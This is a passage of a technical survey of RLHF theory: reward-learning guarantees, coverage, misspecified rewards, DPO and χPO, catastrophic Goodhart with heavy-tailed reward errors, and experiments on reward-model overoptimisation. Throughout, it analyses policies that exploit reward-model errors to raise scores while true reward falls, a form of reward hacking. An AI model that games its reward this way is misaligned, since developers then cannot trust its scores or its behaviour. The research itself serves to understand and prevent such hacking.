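Language models depend on this kind of sharing. If every response had its own unrelated reward, comparisons could determine the reward gap between two responses only if a chain of compared pairs linked them. Ranking $N$ responses would then take at least $N-1$ comparisons, and a language model can give far too many responses for that to be possible.

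### Beyond weighted sums

Real reward models adjust their features during training, so fixed features are a strong assumption. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the pessimistic approach to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the reward function that best fits the choices and keeps every function in the class that fits them almost as well. It then selects the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the kept functions, measured relative to a reference policy.

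They assume that people's choice probabilities follow a known increasing function of the reward gap, that the rewards lie in a known range, and that the class contains the true reward. The regret against any target policy is then at most

$$c\;C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}$$

with high probability, where $c$ is a constant. $\kappa$ plays the part of $1/\gamma$. $\mathcal N$ counts how many meaningfully different reward functions the class contains, and for weighted sums its logarithm is about $d$. A more flexible class therefore needs more data. $C_r$ is a coverage coefficient that compares a reward function's error on the target policy with its typical error on the compared pairs, in the worst case over the class.

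$C_r$ is zero when the target and the reference are the same policy. A developer who uses the policy that generated the data as the reference therefore has a guarantee, with high probability, that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Simply maximising a fitted reward does not give this guarantee, as the invented-source example showed.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the best worst-case policy is hard to compute in general, and they suggest a more practical method that replaces the strict limit on the reward functions with a penalty.

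### Judging whole responses

People usually judge a complete response, and the reward model has to infer which parts of it they liked. Zhan and colleagues prove that this makes the data requirement stricter. The data have to contain the steps of a good response in combination, even if each step already appears often.

Suppose every response has two sentences, each formal or casual, and earns 1 point for each sentence in the style people prefer. The data contain only responses with one sentence of each style, and each style comes first half the time. Coverage looks good when measured one sentence at a time, because no policy can use a style in either position more than twice as often as it appears there in the data. But every response in the data earns exactly 1 point, so either response in a comparison is equally likely to win. Collecting more of these comparisons therefore can't show whether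 people prefer two formal sentences or two casual ones, and a policy that guesses wrong earns 2 points less than the best policy.

The theorem shows that, for any per-step ratio above 1, there are cases in which regret stays above a fixed level no matter how many comparisons people make. Zhan and colleagues also construct cases where a per-step ratio of $C$ over $H$ steps becomes a whole-response ratio of $C^H$. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes another algorithm for learning from a fixed dataset, still assumes that the whole-response ratio is bounded and cites this result as the reason.

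The distinction matters less for a language model than for a robot or a game. Theorists usually define a language model's state as all the text so far, so covering the final token already means covering the text that leads up to it. Step-by-step coverage would be easier to achieve only if a shorter summary of the text were enough to determine the reward of what follows.

Collecting judgments on individual steps can help. Zhan and colleagues analyse a setting where people compare two possible next actions, and prove that choosing the action with the highest estimated value works if the data cover the best policy's states and actions and also sample the alternatives widely. They also assume that close calls between the best action and its rivals are rare, and that people judge an action by the total reward it would earn if every later step were chosen optimally. That judgment is hard to make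 from half a sentence.

### Asking people during training

All these guarantees concern a dataset that already exists. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) studies the case where a developer can ask people for comparisons while the policy is training. Its method converts those comparisons into numerical rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The method starts with every reward function in a known class and one fixed baseline response. Whenever the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new response, the method checks how much the remaining functions differ on the reward gap between that response and the baseline. If they differ little, it returns the gap without collecting human comparisons. Otherwise, people compare the two responses $m$ times, and the method converts the new response's share of wins into a reward gap and discards the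 functions that fit the accumulated answers poorly.

In the invented-source example, the candidate functions would disagree about invented sources as soon as the policy gave a response that cited one. People would then compare that response with the baseline many times, so a single unlucky choice would no longer decide the outcome.

The number of questions to people is at most of order

$$\frac{d_E^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

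apart from logarithmic factors. $d_E$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times, at worst, a new response can expose a disagreement that earlier responses didn't reveal. For a weighted sum of $d$ features it is about $d$. $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the function that links reward gaps to choices, and $g$ is the largest reward error the learning algorithm can tolerate on any response. The bound doesn't depend on how many responses the algorithm generates, so a policy that practises on ten times as many needn't cost any more human labour.

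The strongest guarantee in the previous section assumed that the error is small on every response. This result provides a way to make it small, with high probability, on the responses the algorithm queries, though not on all possible responses. The data don't need to cover a good policy in advance, but the learning algorithm has to explore until it finds one. Wang and colleagues use algorithms that are proven to explore well, whereas PPO as used on language models has no such proof.

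Asking the same question $m$ times is also difficult in practice. If two responses are about equally good, estimating the gap between them to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 independent choices. If the gap is 3, it takes about 2,200. Developers would need hundreds of different people, since one person who sees the same pair again will probably repeat the earlier answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an extension of their method in which one person would independently rank several copies of the same two items.

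### Rankings and prompts

Developers can also ask each person to rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings and split them into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting to these pairs recovers the weights at the usual $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate, where $n$ is the number of rankings. A ranking of nine responses therefore adds only one to $n$, even though it yields 36 pairs. Fitting the whole ranking at once is more efficient when the dataset is large, because splitting it into pairs treats judgments from the same ranking as if they were independent.

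The number of prompts matters too, because a policy trained on a few prompts must also work on new ones. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) isolate this problem in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* by replacing the reward model with the true reward, which they assume is known during training for every response to $n$ prompts. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, and the objective includes the KL penalty.

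Their main condition, feature coverage, concerns the directions in which the features of responses to the training prompts vary. For any response to any prompt, the component of its features outside those directions must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. Under this condition, the shortfall on new prompts is of order $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof uses algorithmic stability, meaning that replacing one training prompt with another changes the trained policy's performance only slightly.

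The bound from Li and colleagues grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{r/n}$, where $r$ is the number of directions the prompts cover, though they describe it as independent of the dimension $d$. Its constant depends on the smallest variance among those directions. Because the total variance of the features is bounded, the smallest variance is at most that total divided by $r$. The bound is therefore a large improvement on $\sqrt{d/n}$ only if responses vary in far fewer directions than the network has features.

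Developers also can't use the result to decide how many comparisons to buy, because it involves no human choices. Li and colleagues show that training recovers the true weights exactly given enough varied prompts, which is possible because the rewards contain no noise.

Li and colleagues also account for the computation needed to optimise the policy, which Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues leave out by assuming that someone can find the best policy for a given reward. In Li and colleagues' analysis, ordinary gradient ascent needs about $n^2$ steps before the optimisation error is as small as the error from having only $n$ prompts. Stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time and is closer to real training, needs about $n^4$ steps.

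### When the true reward is outside the class

All these proofs assume that the class of reward functions contains the true reward. If it doesn't, more data will reduce the uncertainty in the fitted reward but won't make it correct.

Suppose people like 200-word responses best, and the true reward falls by 1 for every 100 words above or below that length. The reward model can only give a fixed bonus per word. People compare 100-word responses with 150-word ones, and 150-word responses with 200-word ones. The longer response is better by 0.5 each time, so the fitted bonus approaches 0.01 per word, which predicts every gap in the data correctly. A policy that maximizes the learned reward and can write up to 400 words will then write 400, where the true reward is 2 below its maximum.

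Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because its set of plausible rewards contains only fixed bonuses per word. With enough data, the set narrows to values close to 0.01, and even the lowest of these favours the longest response. If the data had instead covered lengths from 100 to 300 words evenly, the fitted bonus would have been about zero, so the result depends on which responses people compared.

A larger class can avoid the mistake but needs more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also try to extend their error bound to rewards that aren't weighted sums, but the result has an extra term that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. They leave open how to remove it.

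Training without a separate reward model doesn't in itself avoid the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, adjusts the policy until its own probabilities explain people's choices. It relies on the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{an offset for each prompt}$$

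The offset cancels in every comparison. If the policies available to DPO are exactly those the reward class produces at the same $\beta$, both methods fit the same weights to the same choices and arrive at the same policy. In the example, both would favour longer responses without limit. The methods can differ if the network represents some policies more easily than the corresponding rewards, or the reverse, or if reinforcement learning stops before reaching the exact solution.

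### When people don't choose as the model assumes

The guarantees also require knowing how choices depend on rewards. Wang and colleagues show that if this linking function is unknown, it can be impossible to identify the best policy, even when only two functions are possible. They prove the same for people who always choose the better response, because their choices reveal only the order of the rewards. The order doesn't determine, for example, whether it is better to give a middling response every time or to give an excellent one half the time and a terrible one the other half. That depends on the size of the gaps between the rewards, which the noise in people's choices reveals.

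People's preferences may not fit any reward function. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, no scores can reproduce that cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal data on each pair would give all three the same score. Wang and colleagues cite psychological experiments from 1969 in which people showed cyclic preferences.

For this situation they replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, a policy that people prefer at least half the time on average against any rival. In the cycle, this policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. A developer can look for it by training two policies against each other. People compare a response from each, and the policy whose response they prefer receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. If both learning algorithms keep improving fast enough, the policies' average behaviour approaches the von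 Neumann winner. Regret in the earlier sense is undefined here because there is no true reward to measure it against.

The table sets out the conditions behind each guarantee.

| Source | Reward class | How people choose | Coverage | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weighted sum of $d$ fixed, known features | Bradley-Terry, or its extension to rankings | Compared pairs vary in the directions that distinguish the best policy | Maximum-likelihood fit, then the policy with the best worst-case value |
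| Zhan and colleagues | Any bounded class that contains the true reward | Known increasing function of the reward gap | Data cover the target policy's whole responses, as measured by errors the class can make | FREEHAND, which is hard to compute in general |
| Wang and colleagues, with a true reward | Known class that contains the true reward and has a small eluder dimension | Known function with a minimum slope | None in advance; the learning algorithm explores | Any reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small reward errors, with comparisons on request |
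| Wang and colleagues, without one | None | Any fixed preference probabilities, cycles included | None in advance; the learning algorithms explore | Two policies trained against each other |
| Li and colleagues | Weighted sum of fixed, known features | No choices; training uses true rewards | Features outside the directions covered by the training prompts shrink as $1/n$ | Gradient ascent on the KL-penalised objective |

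## Does keeping the policy close to the starting model limit the harm?

The pessimistic methods above are hard to apply to a language model, so developers mostly rely on the KL penalty to limit the harm from the reward model's errors. But the KL divergence is an average, so a policy can keep it low while making a few rare responses far more probable. The possible harm depends on the size of the reward model's errors on those responses.

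### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward model's score for a response as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward error. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a response from the starting model scores above $x$. The scores are heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

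Otherwise they are light-tailed. The same definition applies to the true reward and to the error. If $\bar F(x) = 1/x^3$, which is heavy-tailed, one response in a million scores above 100. If $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$, which is light-tailed, the probability of a score above 100 is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

### A huge score at almost no divergence

If the scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as one likes. To prove this, Kwa and colleagues pick a high cut-off $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to $c/t$, keeping their relative proportions. A share $c/t$ of the responses now scores more than $t$, so the average score rises by about $c$ or more. For large $t$, the divergence is at most about

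$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as the cut-off rises, while the gain in score remains. Since $c$ can be any number, the gain has no limit. The table applies the construction to the two tails above, with $c = 10$.

| Tail of the scores | Cut-off | Probability of scoring above it, before | After | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
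|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/x^3$ | 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $1/x^3$ | 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| $e^{-x}$ | 1,000 | $10^{-434}$ | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-x}$ | 100,000 | $10^{-43429}$ | 0.01% | 10 | 10.0 |

The construction also works for language models. It multiplies the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on the score, and some next-token policy produces exactly the resulting distribution.

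The true reward hardly moves. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy at divergence $d$ can raise the average true reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 0.07 in the second row, while the score rises by 15. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In their theorem, the policy ends up no better than the starting model. If the true reward had a heavy lower tail, the policy could end up far worse, because the same construction, applied to terrible responses, can lower the average true reward by any amount.

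A stronger penalty doesn't rule these policies out. For any $\beta$, a large enough $c$ makes the KL-penalised objective as high as one likes, so it has no maximum. The exact solution given earlier multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales, but with a heavy tail the total is infinite, so rescaling is impossible.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the second row, the starting model gives a response above the cut-off once in $10^{15}$ draws, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses it has sampled. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow during training, in which case the true reward may grow too. They worry more about developers who adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a fixed target. They argue from a toy model, not a proof, that a policy at that target can still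 raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and they expect it to sacrifice quality to do so.

### When the penalty is enough

The same paper also has a positive theorem. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the KL-penalised optimum rises without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero.

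This result depends mainly on independence. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, they remain independent after this reweighting, so $V$ has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward model at the same $\beta$.

For example, suppose both are normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average true reward then rises to $1/\beta$, just as it would without errors. The errors do waste some of the divergence. At a divergence of 10, the gain in true reward is 3.2, compared with 4.5 for a perfect reward model. But further optimisation always helps, so overoptimisation never sets in. (The optimum exists at every $\beta$ only if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as they do for normal distributions.)

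It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true reward. Suppose the true reward is again standard normal and the reward model is exact except on mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and no amount of optimisation raises the average true reward above 1. Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to reach a given high score.

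Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models probably violate independence. For instance, if a reward model favours longer responses and padding makes a response worse, its largest errors will be on bad responses. They suggest that this dependence explains why earlier experiments measured overoptimisation, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

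### Measuring the tails

They tested two open reward models: an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat, a language model from Meta.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the sorted scores against those expected from a normal distribution. The tails looked light for the OpenAssistant model on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result, since Llama is a much more reasonable starting model than one that produces random tokens.

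Samples of this size contain little information about responses rarer than one in 10,000, so they also ran an automated search for high-scoring text. The search found no text that would make the construction work. A policy that produced the search's best text 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13, but its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

The tests measure the tail of the score, but the positive theorem also needs a light-tailed error. The true reward and the error can both be heavy-tailed and still produce a light-tailed score if their extreme values cancel out. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual, but it could happen if a reward model gives ordinary scores to a few extremely harmful responses. The distribution of scores would look unremarkable, but the errors on those responses would be enormous, and only someone who could measure the true reward would see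 them.

The negative theorem does not apply to bounded scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy at divergence $d$ can raise its average score by at most $\sqrt{d/2}$, so the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Strictly speaking, every language model's scores are bounded, because there are only finitely many texts of limited length. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat scores as heavy-tailed in practice if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. Developers can also clip scores to a fixed range, but this can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

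The KL penalty can still fail when scores are bounded. In the earlier example of one bad response in ten thousand, all scores and true rewards were between 0 and 1, yet the policy lost more than two thirds of its true reward at a divergence of 5.7. The positive theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires an unbounded true reward.

### Charging for the ratio itself

The KL penalty charges for the logarithm of the probability ratio, which is only 6.9 for a response that becomes 1,000 times more probable. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

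$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] - 1 = C^{\pi} - 1$$

It is therefore the coverage coefficient minus 1. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by

$$\max\!\Big(0,\; 1 + \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The factor grows in a straight line with the score, where the KL penalty gives exponential growth. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the chi-squared optimum can make a response at most 21 times as probable, while the KL optimum can make it up to 485 million times as probable. The one bad response in ten thousand would rise to 0.11% instead of 69%.

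The penalty also limits how often the trained policy can give rare excellent responses. If the starting model gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, the trained policy at $\beta = 0.05$ will give it at most 21 times in 10,000, however accurate the reward model is.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues explain why the ratio is the right quantity to charge for. A policy's average error is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\cdot\mathrm{MSE}}$, as shown earlier, so a penalty on $C^{\pi}$ rises wherever the scores become less trustworthy. For the policy that maximises the penalised score, splitting regret as before gives

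$$\mathrm{regret}(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{best}}}\,\mathrm{MSE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^{\pi_{\text{best}}} + \Big[\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\,\mathrm{MSE}} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^{\hat\pi}\Big]$$

The term in brackets never exceeds $\mathrm{MSE}/(2\beta)$, however large $C^{\hat\pi}$ is, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the trained policy's coverage. With $\beta = \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}/C^{\pi_{\text{best}}}}$, the whole bound is $2\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{best}}}\,\mathrm{MSE}}$. For a squared error of 0.0001 and a best policy with a coefficient of 4, that is 0.04. A KL penalty can't cancel the error term in this way, because the KL divergence is at most $\log C^{\hat\pi}$, while the error bound grows with $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$.

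### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the idea without a separate reward model by changing one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO's reward formula with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm, which corresponds to adding the chi-squared and KL penalties together. They keep the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the policy no longer determines the reward. They also clip extreme values.

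The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry choices and a policy class that contains the optimal policy under the combined penalty. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{best}}}/n}$ for $n$ comparisons, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Good coverage of a single policy is no longer enough if people's preferences don't fit any reward function, because the paper proves that in some such cases every method falls short of the von Neumann winner by a fixed amount, however many comparisons people make.

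In their four-response example, with $\beta = 0.05$ as before, the combined penalty lowers the probability of the worthless rare response from about 96% to about 0.5%, and the policy gives the safe response over 99% of the time. Raising $\beta$ makes the KL optimum safer but also leaves more probability on the other worthless response, which the starting model gives about half the time. Even at the best $\beta$, the KL optimum has a regret of about 0.03 against the safe response, about ten times χPO's regret at $\beta = 0.05$.

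The experiment compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether each policy's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
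| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much less sensitive to heavy training, as the theory predicts. It isn't immune, since its win rate at $\beta = 0.05$ fell by 8 points between two and four passes. The same $\beta$ also means a stronger penalty for χPO, whose policies stayed closer to the starting model, so some of the advantage may come from restraint that a DPO user could get with a larger $\beta$. If each method uses its best setting in the table, the difference is 0.7 points, which is within the experimental error. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary.

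### From correlation to true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a chi-squared penalty without assuming a small squared error. They start from the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward on the starting model's responses.

Write $z$ for the true reward and $\hat z$ for the score, each shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting model. The part of the score that the true reward doesn't account for is $e = \hat z - \rho z$. Its average under the starting model is 0 and its variance is $1-\rho^2$. Moving from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$ changes its average by

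$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \big(\pi(y) - \pi_0(y)\big)\,e(y) \le \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again. Substituting $\hat z - \rho z$ for $e$ and rearranging gives a lower bound on the policy's true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z] \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat z] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\Big)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the average score by 1 standard deviation. At a chi-squared divergence of 1.5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.33 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the starting model.

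The right-hand side is zero for the starting model, so a policy that maximises it can't end up worse than that model, but may not end up better either. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would raise both rewards but the bound never exceeds zero. In these cases, part of the variation in scores comes from differences between situations (prompts, in RLHF), which the policy can't change. A reward model that gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones could correlate well with the true reward but be of little use for choosing between two responses to the same prompt. For a single prompt, a slight shift towards higher-scoring responses always makes the bound positive.

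High ranking accuracy doesn't imply a positive correlation. The reward model in the bad-response example ranks 99.98% of pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true reward is negative if the ordinary responses' true rewards have a standard deviation below 0.005. Correlation depends on the size of the differences in reward, so the single error outweighs all the correct rankings.

For their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the simulated judge and trained against a smaller one. The starting model's true reward, as measured by the judge, was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.27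 for the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on the judge because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

The other experiments concern tasks with many steps. In these tasks, developers can penalise differences in the actions a policy takes in each situation, or differences in its occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions it encounters over time. These are the same for a chatbot's single reply but very different in a simulation of insulin treatment, because giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels.

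On that task, the starting policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) and a policy trained without a penalty scored −599. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the starting policy, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6. In a pandemic simulation, however, a KL penalty on occupancy gave the best result (−10.24, compared with −10.68 for the best chi-squared penalty). Whether the penalty compared actions or occupancy therefore mattered more than which divergence it used. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between action and occupancy penalties to become relevant to language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

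### Why many draws can hurt

Best-of-$n$ has no explicit penalty, but $n$ limits how far the policy can move. Whether a large $n$ does harm or only wastes computation depends on the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues study a close relative of best-of-$n$ that picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent, then as the threshold rises, the true reward grows without limit when the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and falls back to the starting model's average when they are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

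The same contrast appears in best-of-n. Suppose the true reward is standard normal. With independent standard normal errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses has an average true reward of 2.7, and the highest-scoring of a million has 3.4. If the errors have the $1/x^3$ tail instead, these averages are roughly 0.2 and 0.04, because the top score almost always belongs to a response with a very large error.

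Huang, Block and colleagues assume nothing about tails or independence and use only the squared error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their best-of-n bound, described earlier, reaches its minimum of 0.14 at about 86 draws when the coefficient is 4 and the squared error is 0.0001. The chi-squared bound for the same values was 0.04.

Best-of-n can do as well as any method if the best policy doesn't depend on very rare responses. If the starting model solves a maths problem 20% of the time, 20 draws all fail only about 1% of the time, and the bound's error term, $\sqrt{n\cdot\mathrm{MSE}}$, is only 0.045. Best-of-n has difficulty when a policy has a low coefficient on average but gets some of its reward from responses that are very rare under the starting model. Finding those responses takes a large $n$, which also produces more responses that the reward model overrates.

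Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws $n$ responses but selects one by rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each response with a probability based on its score. This approximates the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce. More draws make the approximation more accurate without changing its target, so the method doesn't deteriorate as $n$ grows. With the right penalty strength, its regret is of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{best}}}\,\mathrm{MSE}}$, which matches, up to a constant, their lower bound for all methods.

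The experiments compared best-of-n with the pessimistic method on GSM8K, using several starting models and the smallest of the paper's reward models, OASST. As $n$ grew, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell, although the reward model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising. With the pessimistic method, accuracy didn't fall, and the scores levelled off at a point set by the penalty strength. Its peak accuracy was also higher than that of best-of-n in several experiments.

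### Setting the strength

The theory gives a recommended penalty strength for each method, but calculating it requires the true reward. For the chi-squared bound, the best $\beta$ depends on the squared error and on the best policy's coverage, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues write that it is unclear how to choose it from data. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound suggests a penalty of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ standard deviations of the score for each unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, or 0.6 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.8. In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer without a simulated judge would need people to evaluate the policy trained at each strength.

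People could also rate a sample of the starting model's responses to estimate the correlation or the squared error. The sample may miss rare large errors, which would make the recommended penalty too weak.

A developer who knows the squared error but not the best policy's coverage can set $\beta = \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$. For a squared error of 0.0001, this raises the limit on regret only from 0.040 to 0.045 if the coverage coefficient is 4, but from 0.2 to 0.6 if it is 100.

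## What do experiments find when accuracy is compared with the trained model?

The theorems bound how much true reward a policy can lose. To measure how much it does lose, researchers train policies on reward models of different accuracy and compare the results. Some experiments find a correlation of almost 0.9 between a reward model's test score and the performance of the policy trained on it, and others find almost none. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how widely the reward models varied in accuracy, how long optimisation went on, who judged the results, and how closely the reward model matched the policy and its task.

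### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole course of overoptimisation. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a simulated judge. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response the judge scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the judge's score for its responses.

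Write $d$ for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's true reward to 0. Two formulas fit the judge's scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve returns to the starting model's level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at 7.4 times.

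Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results for at most 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same at every size, so the whole benefit of size came from the smaller $\beta$. A small change in $\beta$ can have a large effect. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

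More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one brought no improvement, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

These experiments varied the reward model's size and training data, so they test the effect of accuracy only indirectly. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would hold up equally well under optimisation, even if one reached that loss through larger size and the other through more data. They found only weak evidence for this.

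The falling curves show that the errors weren't independent and normally distributed, because if they had been, the true reward would have kept rising with the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, as in the earlier example of a fixed bonus per word.

Policies trained with DPO and similar methods follow the same kind of curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The fit's typical error is half that of a quadratic curve.

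### Ranking ten reward models

Wen and colleagues compared reward-model accuracy directly with the outcome of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the simulated judge and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 pairings. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and optimised a policy by best-of-1,280 sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty.

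Their outcome measure, which they call regret, is the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved, so higher is better. The positive correlations they report therefore mean that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies.

The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A developer choosing one reward model may care more about whether the most accurate one produces the best policy. Wen and colleagues measured this with the reciprocal of that policy's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The reciprocal averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while a random choice among nine reward models would average 0.31.

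These figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest, partly because the 90 pairings reuse the same ten reward models. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report another PPO comparison with the same reward models and no KL penalty, where the correlation was 0.48 instead of 0.61. A penalty of 0.05 raised it to 0.67, but the average reciprocal rank fell to 0.40, so accuracy predicted the overall order better and the winner less well.

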